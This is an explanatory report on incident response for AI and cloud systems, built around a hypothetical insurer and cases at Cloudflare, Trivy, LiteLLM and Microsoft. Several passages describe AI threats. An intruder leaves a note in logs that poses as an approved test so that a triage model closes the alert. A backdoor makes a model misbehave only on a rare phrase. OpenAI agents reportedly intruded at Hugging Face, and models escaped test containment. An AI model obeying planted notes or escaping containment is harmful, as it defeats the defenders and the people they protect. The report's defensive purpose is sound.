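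According to SecureWorld's *Decoding the Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025*, Microsoft's report calls the defender's response time the single greatest determinant of the final damage. That is probably too strong, because at Hugging Face, narrower permissions for the storage driver might have contained the intruder even if the response had been slow.

### When software may act alone

Feminella and Keyes advise companies to let software disable accounts and isolate machines as soon as it finds a high-confidence threat. ReliaQuest says that its own product contains threats in four minutes on average, but it doesn't say how many isolations were mistaken, which companies would need to know to judge whether the automation is worthwhile.

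Automatic isolation is worthwhile if the damage it prevents, multiplied by the chance that the alert is real, exceeds the harm from a needless stop, multiplied by the chance that the alert is false. In the package example, isolating on the first rule alone makes sense only if a real attack would do more than 111 times as much damage as a needless stop. With the second signal, the threshold falls to 1.4 times, or about 42 times if there is one malicious package a month. Cutting off a converter pod easily meets even the 42-times threshold, because a few letters can wait an hour and a stolen database would be a disaster. Isolating the claims tool's inference server during a busy morning might not meet it.

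Many machines work in step during a training job, so isolating one can halt the whole run, and stopping a run needs a separate decision. Software can often take a milder step, such as blocking the suspicious machine's internet connections while letting it keep exchanging data with neighbouring machines. This keeps the job running but leaves an intruder free to move between those machines.

A new release can also cause trouble if it changes the behaviour of 200 pods at once, because a rule that isolates anything unusual may cut off all of them and do more harm than most intruders. Someone who learned how the rule worked could also trigger it on purpose. The insurer could allow the software to isolate at most three machines an hour and page both duty staff when it reaches the limit. A large, fast attack would reach the limit too, so a person would have to decide within minutes whether the cause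 was an intruder or a release. The application team can make that decision easier by telling the security team before each release.

### AI triage

Triage means deciding which alerts deserve a closer look. Software has done part of this work for years, and language models can now read an alert, gather the related logs and write up a probable explanation. CrowdStrike says its threat hunters deal with too much activity for people to review by hand. They analyse seven trillion events a day, which produce 14 million daily leads for investigation, and they send customers about 36,000 notices a year, or one for every 142,000 leads.

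The measured benefits are mostly time savings. Elastic reports that its own security staff cut the time to triage an alert from 30 minutes to under three. If the insurer did as well on the 100 daily alerts from its package rule, the daily work would fall from 50 hours to under five. Elastic also tested its triage software on a reconstruction of the Hugging Face intrusion, and the software grouped the scattered alerts into a single attack. But Elastic built the reconstruction from public reports and mock data, so the test shows that the software can connect the right alerts once they exist, but gives little evidence of how well it would work among a real company's many irrelevant alerts.

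Speed is also easier to measure than accuracy. A model that wrongly closes the only real alert in 100 still saves 45 hours, and the mistake may go unnoticed for months. The security team can have an analyst recheck ten closed alerts a day, which at Prophet Security's rate takes between a third and half of a shift. Real attacks are rare, so the sample will seldom include one, but it will show whether the model's explanations are sound or just well worded.

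AI agents also add to the noise, and CrowdStrike finds that they now trigger leads at 2.5 times the rate that people do. Some of those agents are probably employees' coding assistants, which install packages and search through files much as an intruder would. Elastic lists behaviors that distinguish an attacking agent from a human attacker, such as repeating an action that has already worked or following a skilled step with a meaningless one. It recommends that analysts use these behaviors as context and advises against blocking anything based on them alone. They also wouldn't distinguish a hostile agent from a clumsy legitimate one, so the analyst would need to ask the team that runs the agent.

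The triage model reads text that the intruder may have written, including file names and commands. CrowdStrike counted more than 90 organisations in 2025 where attackers had planted malicious instructions in legitimate AI tools. An intruder could try the same on a triage model by leaving a note in the logs that presents the activity as an approved test. To guard against this, the insurer can let the model raise an alert's priority on its own but require a person to confirm before it closes any alert about a machine with powerful credentials. That person should call the team supposed to be running the test to check the intruder's note.

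## Containment and recovery

If the duty analyst calls the team named in the intruder's note and nobody there is running a test, the insurer has a confirmed intrusion. The analyst can cut off a machine under the insurer's isolation rules, but the other four teams are responsible for most of the work that follows, from copying disks to replacing passwords.

The 2012 edition of NIST's incident response guide treated incident response as a separate job for a separate team. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), explains that this was realistic then because incidents were fairly rare and recovery usually took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

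### Eight steps and who decides them

The guide by Nelson and colleagues describes roles instead of a fixed procedure. Incident handlers confirm the intrusion, collect evidence and limit the damage, while engineers and administrators help with repairs. Asset owners, who are in charge of a system or its data, advise on what to restore first. Leadership may decide on the most disruptive actions, such as shutting down or rebuilding a critical service. The guide recommends a written policy that names the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down systems.

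The insurer could apply these roles as follows:

| Step | Who does the work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the intrusion | Duty analyst and duty platform engineer | Duty analyst, within the isolation rules |
| Preserve evidence | Security, with infrastructure copying disks and memory | Head of security |
| Remove the intruder | Platform and infrastructure | Head of security |
| Replace credentials | Every team that issues or uses one | Head of security |
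| Rebuild machines | Infrastructure for nodes, platform for what runs on them | The owner in the recovery column |
| Verify data and models | Data and platform | The owner in the recovery column |
| Restore service | Platform and application | An executive above all five teams |
| Declare the end | Security, with a signed statement from each team | The same executive |

The order of containment and recovery steps matters because some can ruin others. Cleaning a machine destroys evidence, and if new credentials are issued while the intruder is still inside, the intruder can read them. The old credentials should stop working at once, but new ones should go only to rebuilt machines, so some services will be down until their machines are rebuilt.

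The head of security decides which credentials to replace because each replacement may interrupt a service, and the team that runs the service would be tempted to delay the replacement.

### Stopping the intruder and keeping the evidence

A machine's memory can hold evidence that its disk doesn't, such as a program that the intruder ran without saving. The ways of stopping an intruder on a node differ in how much of this they preserve:

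| Action | Effect on the intruder | Evidence | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the node | Loses contact with it | Memory and disk survive | Everything on the node is cut off |
| Switch the node off | Loses it entirely | Disk survives, memory is gone | Everything on the node stops |
| Delete the affected pod | Loses that copy of the program | Usually both are gone | A short interruption |

Isolation is usually the best choice because it interrupts service no more than switching the node off and preserves more evidence. But if a malicious program is already deleting or encrypting files, the infrastructure team should switch the node off and accept the loss of evidence, since the program can continue without a network. If platform engineers delete the pod, as they would to fix an ordinary fault, Kubernetes may start a new copy within seconds with the same flaw and permissions.

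Defenders may also have reason to watch an intruder briefly before acting, because an intruder who loses one account may switch to another they haven't found. If a spy has been inside for four months, another day probably adds little harm. But the intruder at Hugging Face moved so fast that waiting a day would have been a serious mistake. The insurer could let its head of security wait up to four hours, but require her to cut the intruder off immediately if data starts to leave.

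The head of applications should agree with management in advance how long each service can be down, because during an incident every service will seem essential to the people who run it. If the drafting tool is down for a day, claims handlers can write their own letters and the insurer pays some overtime, but an outage of the payment system would leave customers without money.

### Why old credentials keep working

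Replacing a credential means creating a new one, installing it in every program that needs it, and revoking the old one. At the insurer, the application team issues the password for the conversation database, the platform team stores it, and both the claims tool and one of the data team's nightly reports use it. The report will break if the application team revokes the old password before the report has the new one, so the application team waits to hear from the data team, which may not know that anyone is waiting. Meanwhile, the platform team has stored the new password and marked the task as finished, although the intruder can still use the old one.

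Even a very careful company is likely to miss something. If it has 2,000 credentials to replace and replaces each with probability 0.999, the chance that it misses none is

0.999^2000 ≈ 0.135

or about 14%. On average it misses two. The chance improves if there are fewer credentials or if somebody checks the work:

| Credentials to replace | Chance of replacing each one | Chance that none is missed |
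|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.9% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 99.99% | 82% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 82% |
| 200 | 99.99% | 98% |

In a simple check, a second person tries each old credential, and the insurer counts the task as finished only when the service rejects it. If this catches nine out of ten mistakes, the insurer moves from the first row to the second. Short-lived credentials reduce the number because they expire automatically.

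If the logs show that the intruder read only 40 credentials, the chance of replacing all 40 is 96% even without a second check. But a first search of the logs may miss most of the stolen credentials, as it did at Hugging Face. The insurer should therefore use the logs to decide which credentials to replace first, but still replace the rest.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but they probably cluster, for instance on a forgotten server that holds ten keys. If all mistakes came in groups of ten, the chance of missing nothing would rise to 82%, but a company that did miss something would miss ten credentials at once. A missed credential does harm only if the intruder has it and it opens something useful, as happened at Cloudflare.

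### Cloudflare's four missed credentials

In October 2023, intruders broke into Okta, the identity company, and stole customers' credentials. Okta told Dark Reading that it had notified customers on 19 October and advised them to rotate their credentials. Cloudflare, one of those customers, replaced thousands of credentials but missed those for one access token and three service accounts. If "thousands" means 4,000, it replaced 99.9% of them.

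Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare left the four credentials in place because staff mistakenly believed nobody used them. That belief was a reason to revoke them immediately and see whether anyone complained, as with the insurer's forgotten demonstration server.

An intruder, probably working for a government, began trying the credentials on 14 November. They used the token and one of the service accounts to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. They then created an ordinary-looking user account, which would keep working if Cloudflare closed the service account. They also copied 76 code repositories to a server they controlled inside the company. Cloudflare couldn't confirm that the code had left, but treated it as stolen.

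On 23 November, Thanksgiving Day, the security team received an automated alert two minutes after the intruder gave the service account more rights. Analysts disabled that account within 35 minutes of the alert, and 48 minutes later they found and disabled an account the intruder had created. But the intruder had also installed remote-control software and was last known to be active at 10:44 the next morning, nearly 19 hours after the alert. The team was still right to disable the first account at once, because it had administrator rights, and they kept looking afterwards, as they needed to.

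Other controls kept the damage small. The intruder tried and failed to get into many other systems, and Prince and colleagues report no effect on customer data or on Cloudflare's global network. Even so, from 27 November to 5 January, a large part of the technical staff, inside and outside the security team, worked on little but the clean-up. They replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems for signs of the intruder, and reinstalled every machine in the global network. The intruder had also failed to enter a new data centre in São Paulo, but Cloudflare still sent its equipment back to the manufacturers for inspection. The manufacturers found nothing, and Cloudflare replaced the equipment anyway.

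Some of this was probably more than the evidence required. But the intruder had read documents about how the network works and bug-tracker entries about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach, and Cloudflare could not be sure that its logs showed everything. A company in this position should plan its recovery on a system the intruder can't reach, and the platform team has to prepare that system beforehand.

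### From Trivy to LiteLLM

In March 2026, one company's incomplete credential rotation harmed others. Aqua Security maintains Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for known flaws. In late February, intruders exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's automated build system and stole a privileged token. Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials. In *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), Aqua acknowledged that the rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and that credentials which still worked left the intruders with access. On 19 March, they used that access to publish altered versions of Trivy that stole credentials from the machines running them.

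Containment may also have failed because of timing. According to *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, Aqua did not revoke all the credentials at once and took a few days to replace them. During that time, the intruder could possibly have used an old token that still worked to read the new credentials, though OSV does not confirm this. If so, Aqua could have replaced every credential on its list and still not have shut the intruder out. Teams should therefore first revoke any credential that can read or create others.

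Aqua contained the 19 March attack in about three hours, but the intruder returned on 22 March and published two more altered versions. Aqua's staff noticed the new activity while bringing in an outside response firm. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns that people could have downloaded affected versions from its public store of container images until early on 23 March. Aqua has found no sign that the intruder reached its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems with separate credentials.

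LiteLLM's automated builds ran Trivy as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses: every build step ran in one shared environment, that environment had access to long-lived credentials for publishing releases, and LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a particular version. They believe the altered Trivy read those credentials. On 24 March the intruder published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes.

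| Link in the chain | Who could have broken it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A token leaks from Trivy's build system | Aqua | Correct the settings |
| Some credentials survive the rotation | Aqua | Revoke all of them together and test each one |
| LiteLLM's build runs the altered Trivy | LiteLLM | Pin Trivy to exact code that somebody has checked |
| Trivy can read the release credentials | LiteLLM | Run the scan in a separate environment |
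| Users install the malicious LiteLLM | Each user's platform team | Wait some days before installing new versions |
| Stolen credentials still work | Each user's teams | Replace everything the affected machine could reach |

Pinning Trivy's companion tool for automated builds to a version name would not have been enough, because the intruder redirected 76 of the tool's 77 version names to altered code. CircleCI, whose service ran LiteLLM's builds, says in its *Reminder* to customers that the incident is not related to its product. That is fair, because LiteLLM chose which credentials each build step could read. But a platform team at the insurer might easily assume that the build service isolated the steps from each other.

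One known victim was Mercor, the recruiting company. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) estimates that the campaign potentially exposed more than 2,500 organisations, 95% of them before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. Only the remaining 5%, about 125 organisations, would have been exposed during the 40 minutes those versions were on PyPI. SOCRadar sells threat monitoring, and its estimate counts potential exposure rather than confirmed theft, but if its dates are right, most of the harm came from earlier stages of the attack.

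Aqua's statement confirms that an incomplete credential rotation allowed the attack of 19 March. LiteLLM, by contrast, had no earlier breach to clean up when its release credentials were stolen. It then deleted or replaced all the affected keys and any related ones, and stopped publishing new versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a new version on 30 March, from a rebuilt release system.

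### A key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM's second compromise came from a mistake of its own. On 27 May 2026, somebody at the company published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that staff quickly noticed, removed the file and identified the key as one to revoke, but nobody revoked it. An intruder used it 136 days later, on 10 October. The tool held a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave the intruder control of all the organisation's code. The clean-up in March could not have prevented this, because the key leaked two months later. A company needs somebody to track each exposed key until it stops working, even when there is no incident.

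The malicious release appeared at 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had the PyPI copy frozen by 13:23. The container images stayed available until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who could remove them. LiteLLM could have avoided those 57 extra minutes of exposure by giving someone on duty access to both PyPI and the container registry.

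In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) cites the cloud security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the release. Users who learned of the problem when PyPI froze the package had less than three hours to replace their credentials. In that time, the insurer's platform team would have to find the affected machines and its infrastructure team would have to revoke those machines' cloud credentials.

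LiteLLM then removed every member of its GitHub organisation except one account that it was confident the intruder hadn't touched. This was crude, but it meant nobody had to work out which other accounts were safe before acting. The insurer would need a reserve administrator account ready before doing the same, or it would lock out the people who do the repairs.

### Proving that models and data are unchanged

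LiteLLM acknowledges that its own release system "built, signed and published" the malicious October version. A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file was safe when the system signed it. LiteLLM replaced its signing key and later switched to signing without a stored key. That makes the key harder to steal, but an intruder who controls the release system could still get a malicious file signed.

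After an intrusion, engineers check whether a model file has been changed by comparing fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The platform team records each model's fingerprint when it stores the file, then computes it again after the intrusion. The security team should keep the recorded fingerprints where the platform team's administrators can't alter them, because an intruder with those administrators' rights could change both the model and its recorded fingerprint.

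Checking fingerprints works well for finished weights, and reading a one-terabyte file at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. A 500-terabyte training dataset would take almost six days at that speed, or 14 hours with ten machines sharing the work. Datasets also change for legitimate reasons. The insurer's converter adds new text every day, so the data team needs a fingerprint for each day's additions. The safest remedy for days when the intruder was inside is to convert the original letters again on a clean machine, provided the originals match their own fingerprints.

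Checkpoints are harder to verify because no earlier copies exist to compare them with. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 4,000 GPUs at $3 per GPU per hour, or $12,000 an hour (invented figures). An intruder enters on Monday, and the training software saves dozens of checkpoints before the laboratory finds out on Thursday. Going back to the last clean checkpoint from Monday would discard 72 hours of training, which cost $864,000.

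Engineers can rerun a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and compare the result with the next checkpoint. But GPUs don't always produce the same numbers twice, so small differences are normal and might hide a deliberate change. Testing the model's answers can also miss a change, because somebody may have altered the model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a rare phrase. If the intruder made that change through the training data, the model's fingerprint would still match the one on record, because the fingerprint was recorded after training.

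What the laboratory can trust therefore depends mostly on when the intrusion began and what the intruder could write to. If the logs show that the intruder could read the training data but never change it, keeping the later checkpoints is reasonable. If the logs are missing, going back to Monday's checkpoint is safer. An executive above the research team should decide, with written advice from the security team, because the research team would bear the delay but the model's users would be harmed by a hidden alteration.

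### Who may stop a training run

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The 35 seconds start when the order is given, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem, reach someone with authority and persuade them. In the insurer's example of an isolated node, getting the owner's consent took 27 minutes. With a delay that long, cutting the technical step from 35 seconds to five would make almost no difference.

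The figure also doesn't specify who may give the order, whether one person can give it alone, or who can cancel it. A researcher might see the danger first but want the run to finish, while an analyst might be able to halt the job without knowing the consequences. Nelson and colleagues recommend a policy that names who may disconnect or shut down systems, which could settle these questions if the laboratory includes training jobs in it.

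Stopping a model's output is most useful when the model itself is causing the harm, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A human intruder who has taken credentials from the training machines can keep using those credentials after the output stops. In that case, the infrastructure team would also have to disconnect the machines from the network, preferably leaving them switched on to preserve the evidence.

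A short halt is much cheaper than a long one. Suppose the laboratory saves a checkpoint every two hours, so a sudden halt loses one hour of work on average, and restarting takes another hour. A four-hour halt then loses six hours of computing, worth $72,000, and a three-day halt loses 74 hours, worth $888,000. A 60-day run costs about $17.3 million, so two mistaken four-hour halts would add less than 1% to the cost.

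This suggests giving one person the power to stop a run and another the power to keep it stopped. The analyst on duty could order a halt of up to four hours without asking anyone, and an executive would have to decide within that time whether to extend it. The analyst would need the same protection from blame for a mistaken halt as for a mistaken isolation. Both the head of security and the research team should have to agree to an early restart, because researchers losing $12,000 of computing an hour have a strong reason to believe the problem is over.

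A halt may interrupt more than one experiment. If customers use a model on the same machines, they lose service too, and an intruder could provoke halts to cause disruption. The laboratory can reduce both problems by keeping customer services on separate machines and requiring a second person's approval after two halts in a week.

### Reopening and declaring the end

Asset owners should set the order in which services return, since the head of application knows that claims payments matter more than translations. Some shared systems have to come first whatever the owners prefer. At the insurer, engineers could not repair anything else until they could log in. Nelson and colleagues suggest keeping written procedures for urgent work such as redeploying the main login system.

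Management will want to declare the incident over as soon as the services work again, which can be too early. Aqua's staff removed the altered software on 19 March, and the intruder was back three days later. The insurer's executive should ask for specific proof before signing the declaration. Each team confirms that its services refuse every old credential, that it has rebuilt the affected machines, and that its data and models match their fingerprints. If a team can't confirm something, it tells the executive, who either delays the declaration or accepts the risk in writing.

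An outside check is useful because the people who did the repairs may overlook their own mistakes. Cloudflare had the security company CrowdStrike investigate independently, which found nothing that Cloudflare had missed. A smaller company could ask engineers from an uninvolved team to test whether the old credentials still work.

The declaration should also end the temporary arrangements, such as emergency access for outside investigators and firewall rules added during the incident. The security team should, however, keep an alert on every revoked credential for several months. If the intruder tries one again, the duty analyst learns that the intruder is still interested and which stolen credentials they have.

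## Organising the teams and testing the hand-offs

After an intrusion, the insurer's management may want to reorganise its teams. The ownership table can still apply afterwards because it names a person for each defensive step. But the organisation chart affects how much expert help those people get and how many hand-offs each task needs. Companies can arrange security work in four main ways, or mix them.

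### Where to put the security staff

In the simplest arrangement, a central security team does most of the defensive work. Everyone knows who is responsible for each task, so teams rarely assume that another team is handling it. This works less well as the company grows. In *Understanding Roles and Responsibilities*, a chapter on how Google organises security, Adkins, Vesuna and colleagues imagine a company with six products, each behind 20 firewalls. A central team that maintains all 120 has to understand six products in detail, which leads to outages and slow changes. If the team also can't order others to make changes, the same failures recur. Product teams may start to treat it as an obstacle and launch without telling it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found that a central team can delay launches when it grows more slowly than the number of developers.

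A company can instead place security specialists inside its product teams. Google does this for its most complex products, such as Android and Chrome, which each have their own security team. At the insurer, a specialist in the data team would probably have asked what the document converter's account could read, but would have had less reason to ask which other systems its credentials could reach. Specialists are also scarce. If the insurer has six and places one in each of the other four teams, two are left to monitor everything and investigate incidents. A specialist whose pay depends on the head of data may hesitate to delay that manager's release. Google keeps its central security team under a separate senior leader partly to avoid such conflicts.

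A third option is for product teams to secure what they run. AWS's *Distribute security ownership* recommends copying the cloud's shared responsibility model inside a company, so that application teams take on part of the work. The people who make security decisions can then make the changes themselves. AWS trained about 2,000 of its own developers to think about security. AWS (2022) reports 22.5% fewer medium- and high-severity findings in security reviews, or 15,973 fewer, which implies that about 55,000 remained. This is the best figure available for any of the four arrangements, but it comes from the company that runs the programme, and it measures findings, which may not track breaches. Teams that joined the programme may also have been more careful to begin with. AWS kept the central team, which still has to validate the developers' decisions, according to AWS's *SEC11-BP08 Build a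 program that embeds security ownership in workload teams*.

Spreading the work too widely slows the response to an attack. CISA (2024) describes an exercise in which its red team, specialists who attack an organisation with its permission, broke into a US federal agency. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* recounts that the red team stayed on the network for five months before telling the agency's defenders. CISA concluded that bureaucratic processes and decentralised teams had hindered the defenders. Security Intelligence's *New cybersecurity advisory highlights defense in depth strategies* adds that fragmented IT teams and unclear lines of accountability kept them from deploying countermeasures quickly. The agency also had weak controls and poor logs, so its structure only partly explains why the red team could stay for five months.

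The last arrangement relies on a platform team that builds safe settings into the tools everyone uses. For the 120 firewalls, Adkins and colleagues suggest that product teams propose changes and an automated system, run by the security team, checks and installs them. The insurer's platform team could similarly offer a template for new containers that blocks the metadata service and grants no stored credentials. A new project would then have these protections even if nobody on it had thought about security. But a mistake in the template would affect every project, and the template would not protect the forgotten demonstration server or software that the sales department buys.

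| Arrangement | Gap it closes | Gap it opens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central security team | Teams each assume another has the task | Security staff don't know the products well | More specialists for every new product; queues before launches |
| Security staff inside product teams | Teams make choices without expert advice | Few people follow an attack from one product to the next | At least one specialist per team, plus cover for absences |
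| Product teams secure what they run | Owners can't make the change themselves | Uneven standards and slow joint responses | Training and developers' time |
| Platform team with safe defaults | New systems start with unsafe settings | Systems outside the platform; shared mistakes | Engineers to build and maintain the defaults |

For the insurer, safe defaults are probably the best place to start, because five teams already share one cluster. The insurer would still need a small central team for detection, and one trained engineer in each of the other teams to communicate with the central team. The head of platform already has 14 of the 30 cells in the ownership table, so she would need more staff before taking on the templates.

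### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft combines all four arrangements in its Secure Future Initiative (SFI), which it launched in November 2023. It expanded the programme in May 2024, after a US government review of an intrusion into its email service. That review, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024), found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

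The intruders, whom the Board links to China, had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them make their own login tokens. Microsoft had automated the replacement of such keys in its system for business customers but still replaced them by hand in its older consumer system. After the manual process contributed to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys. It had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams how old the active keys were.

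A consumer key should still not have worked on business email, but Microsoft had begun publishing both kinds of key in one place without adequately updating the software that told them apart. This let the intruders use the old key to open almost any account on the email service. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft has never established how they obtained the key.

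The Board urged Microsoft's chief executive to hold senior officers accountable for a reform plan. In *Security above all else*, Microsoft tied part of its senior leaders' pay to meeting security plans and milestones. This gives executives a personal stake in losses that would otherwise fall mostly on customers. The effect depends on how much of their pay is tied to the milestones and who sets them, since executives who help set their own can choose easy ones.

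Microsoft also appointed deputy CISOs, each accountable for one area. Its *September 2024 progress report* (2024) lists 13 areas, including AI, Azure, identity and gaming. Deputies in an engineering division report into that division, while those with company-wide functions report to the CISO. They all sit on a council responsible for the company's overall cyber risk. A deputy inside a division can learn about a problem early but may have to argue with their own boss about fixing it, so the council gives them a second way to escalate it. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) added three functions, including one for suppliers, where the Drift tokens showed how easily ownership gets lost.

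The same 2024 report says that developers tend to work around security rules that slow them down. Microsoft therefore tries to make the secure way of building software the quickest. It calls this a "paved path" and requires teams to use a path once it has proved useful. It also keeps inventories that record who owns each component.

The latest figures, from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), are the company's own:

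| Measure | July 2026 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| User and device pairs with login protection that resists phishing | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| Isolation of credentials across internal boundaries | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| Build pipelines blocked from unapproved package sources | 83% | 17% |
| Resources with public access removed | Over 732,000 | Not given |

The third row is the most worrying, because a malicious package can get into a build through an unapproved source. The programme as a whole has moved slowly recently. In November 2025, five of its 28 objectives were nearly complete and 12 had made significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three that had reached their target, three that were nearly complete and 12 that had made significant progress. If the total is still 28, the number further behind fell from 11 to ten in eight months.

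Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) puts Microsoft's security effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects the claim that this was the largest such effort in history, because Microsoft didn't halt development of its main products as it had in a security campaign 22 years earlier. The Board had suggested that Microsoft consider delaying new features until security improved.

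These figures show that Microsoft has installed many controls, but not that intrusions have become fewer or smaller. The pay link, the deputies and the engineering work all arrived within a few months of each other, so it would be hard to tell which of them caused any improvement. The result most relevant to gaps between teams comes from a new AI system that examines a service's code, identity settings, network and running state together to find attack routes that a review of any single layer would miss. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of its findings, which means few false alarms, but that figure doesn't measure how many routes the system overlooked.

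### Shared fate

Google also wants to change the relationship between the cloud provider and the customer. Chuvakin (2023), who advises Google Cloud's security office, complains in *Why Shared Fate is a Better Way to Manage Cloud Risk* that breaches lead to finger-pointing under the shared responsibility model. Part of the problem, according to ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility*, is that the customer can't see how secure the provider's tool is and the provider can't see how securely the customer uses it. Google's alternative is "shared fate", in which the provider actively helps keep the customer secure.

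Google Cloud supplies blueprints, ready-made configurations with its security recommendations already switched on. It also gives customers firmer advice about settings. Its insurance programme with Munich Re and Allianz, still in preview, lets customers send the insurers data about their security when they ask for a quote. Google justifies these measures by saying that customers' misconfigurations cause most cloud breaches, but the list it cites ranks misconfiguration third.

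The programme delivers less than its name suggests. Google's customers remain responsible for their data and access policies, and any payment after a breach would come from an insurance company. In Varian's model, the blueprints usefully lower the customer's cost of effort but barely change what the provider stands to lose. A provider that refunded fees after a breach, or paid part of the loss, would share the customer's fate more literally.

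Much of the help also consists of products that Google sells, some in premium versions. Charging extra for security features can affect whether a customer detects an attack. The State Department discovered the Microsoft intrusion with an alert built on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, and few if any of the other victims had bought that log. The Cyber Safety Review Board later recommended that providers include such logs at no extra charge.

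Shared fate may work better inside a company, where management can change what each side stands to lose. The insurer's platform team acts as a provider to the other teams. Management could judge the head of platform partly on incidents in systems built from her templates, even when another team chose the bad setting. That would give her a reason to make the settings hard to get wrong. The other heads should stay responsible for the steps assigned to them in the ownership table, or they may grow careless because the head of platform shares the blame.

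### Rehearsing one attack around a table

Whatever arrangement the insurer chooses, it can test the hand-offs before a real attack by running a tabletop exercise, a meeting in which the teams talk through an imaginary one. Google Cloud recommends basing the script on a threat model, an analysis of how somebody might attack a system, and doing so while engineers are still designing the system and can easily change it.

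Suppose that in the insurer's script, a careless new release has given the document converter permission to read one stored password, which opens the application team's conversation database. An intruder in the converter would then move through areas that the data, platform and application teams are responsible for. The facilitator describes only what each team would see in its own logs, and asks who would notice, whom they would tell and what that person could do. Nobody needs to know the technical details of the attack.

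OmniSOC's *Tabletop Exercises*, guidance from a university security centre, recommends a facilitator, a separate note-taker, at least an hour of discussion and a 30-minute debrief. With ten people, that takes at least 15 hours of staff time, which is little enough to run the exercise every quarter.

The facilitator can make the script harder by moving the attack to a Saturday or by announcing that the head of application isn't answering the phone. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, an account of a panel on the Hugging Face intrusion, suggests also rehearsing against an intruder who is trying to stay hidden, since the agents in that attack were noisy because nobody had told them to avoid detection. It also suggests planning for a hosted AI model refusing to help, as happened to Hugging Face. The advice is based on the panelists' experience, and they offered no measurements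 of whether rehearsed teams lose less.

A tabletop exercise mainly reveals disagreements, such as two teams each saying that the other would revoke the password. It is a poor way to measure time, because people estimate how long a call would take on a good day and don't have to look up the phone number.

### Repeating it as a controlled exercise

Google Cloud advises following the discussion with a hands-on exercise for the engineers. At the insurer, two staff members could set up a copy of the converter and a database of invented conversations, then produce the warning signs a real intruder would. The other teams would respond as if the attack were real, while an observer records each hand-off. All the figures here are invented.

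| Hand-off | Estimate at the table (minutes) | Time in the exercise (minutes) | Could the person act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to duty analyst | 5 | 9 | Yes, cut off the converter |
| Analyst to platform engineer on duty | 5 | 12 | Yes, withdrew the permission |
| Platform to application team | 10 | 55 | No, only the team's head could revoke the password |
| Application to data team, whose nightly report uses the password | 5 | 34 | Yes, after finding the report's author |
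| Total | 25 | 110 | |

In the tabletop discussion, the teams estimated that they would need slightly less time than the 29 minutes or so an average criminal intruder takes to move to another system. In the exercise, they took more than four times as long as they had estimated, and half of that time was spent on one hand-off. The application engineer answered the call promptly but had no permission to revoke the password. A record of answering times alone would not have shown the missing permission. If the insurer gives the duty engineer that permission and the hand-off then takes ten minutes, the total falls to 65 minutes.

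The insurer should repeat the exercise a few months later to see whether the repair worked. It should use a different route, because the teams will remember the first one.

Adkins and colleagues recommend getting agreement from executives and lawyers before an exercise and setting limits, such as no access to customer data and no disruption of working services. Real intruders ignore such limits, so the insurer has to examine the excluded systems in some other way. The organisers must also decide whom to warn. Everyone learns faster if the defenders know the plan, but then the exercise can't show whether the defenders would have noticed the attack. The insurer could announce its first exercise to everyone and tell only the head of security and one executive about the second.

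An exercise can cause harm if it reaches systems outside the test. Kennedy (2026), in *Agentic containment escapes*, blames the AI incidents of summer 2026, including the one at Hugging Face, on badly set up cybersecurity exercises. In some of these exercises, a mistaken setting gave models internet access, and a simulated attack reached other companies' real systems. Kennedy points out that telling a model to stay within limits doesn't create a barrier. Before the insurer's exercise starts, an infrastructure engineer who isn't organising it should therefore check that the test systems can't reach any others. The check matters even more if the insurer uses AI agents to play the intruder.

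*Weathering the Unexpected* describes how Google goes much further. For several days each year, staff deliberately cause failures across the company to find weaknesses in its systems and procedures. In one exercise, Google switched off a data centre to simulate an earthquake and discovered services that ran nowhere else. Some teams had moved their services to their own workstations to escape the effects, so the organisers disconnected the nearby headquarters too.

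Exercises like Google's and CISA's are good evidence that testing finds gaps organisations didn't know about. It is harder to establish whether the organisations then suffer less harm, because that would require comparing them with similar organisations that ran no exercises.

### Measuring hand-offs and gaming the measures

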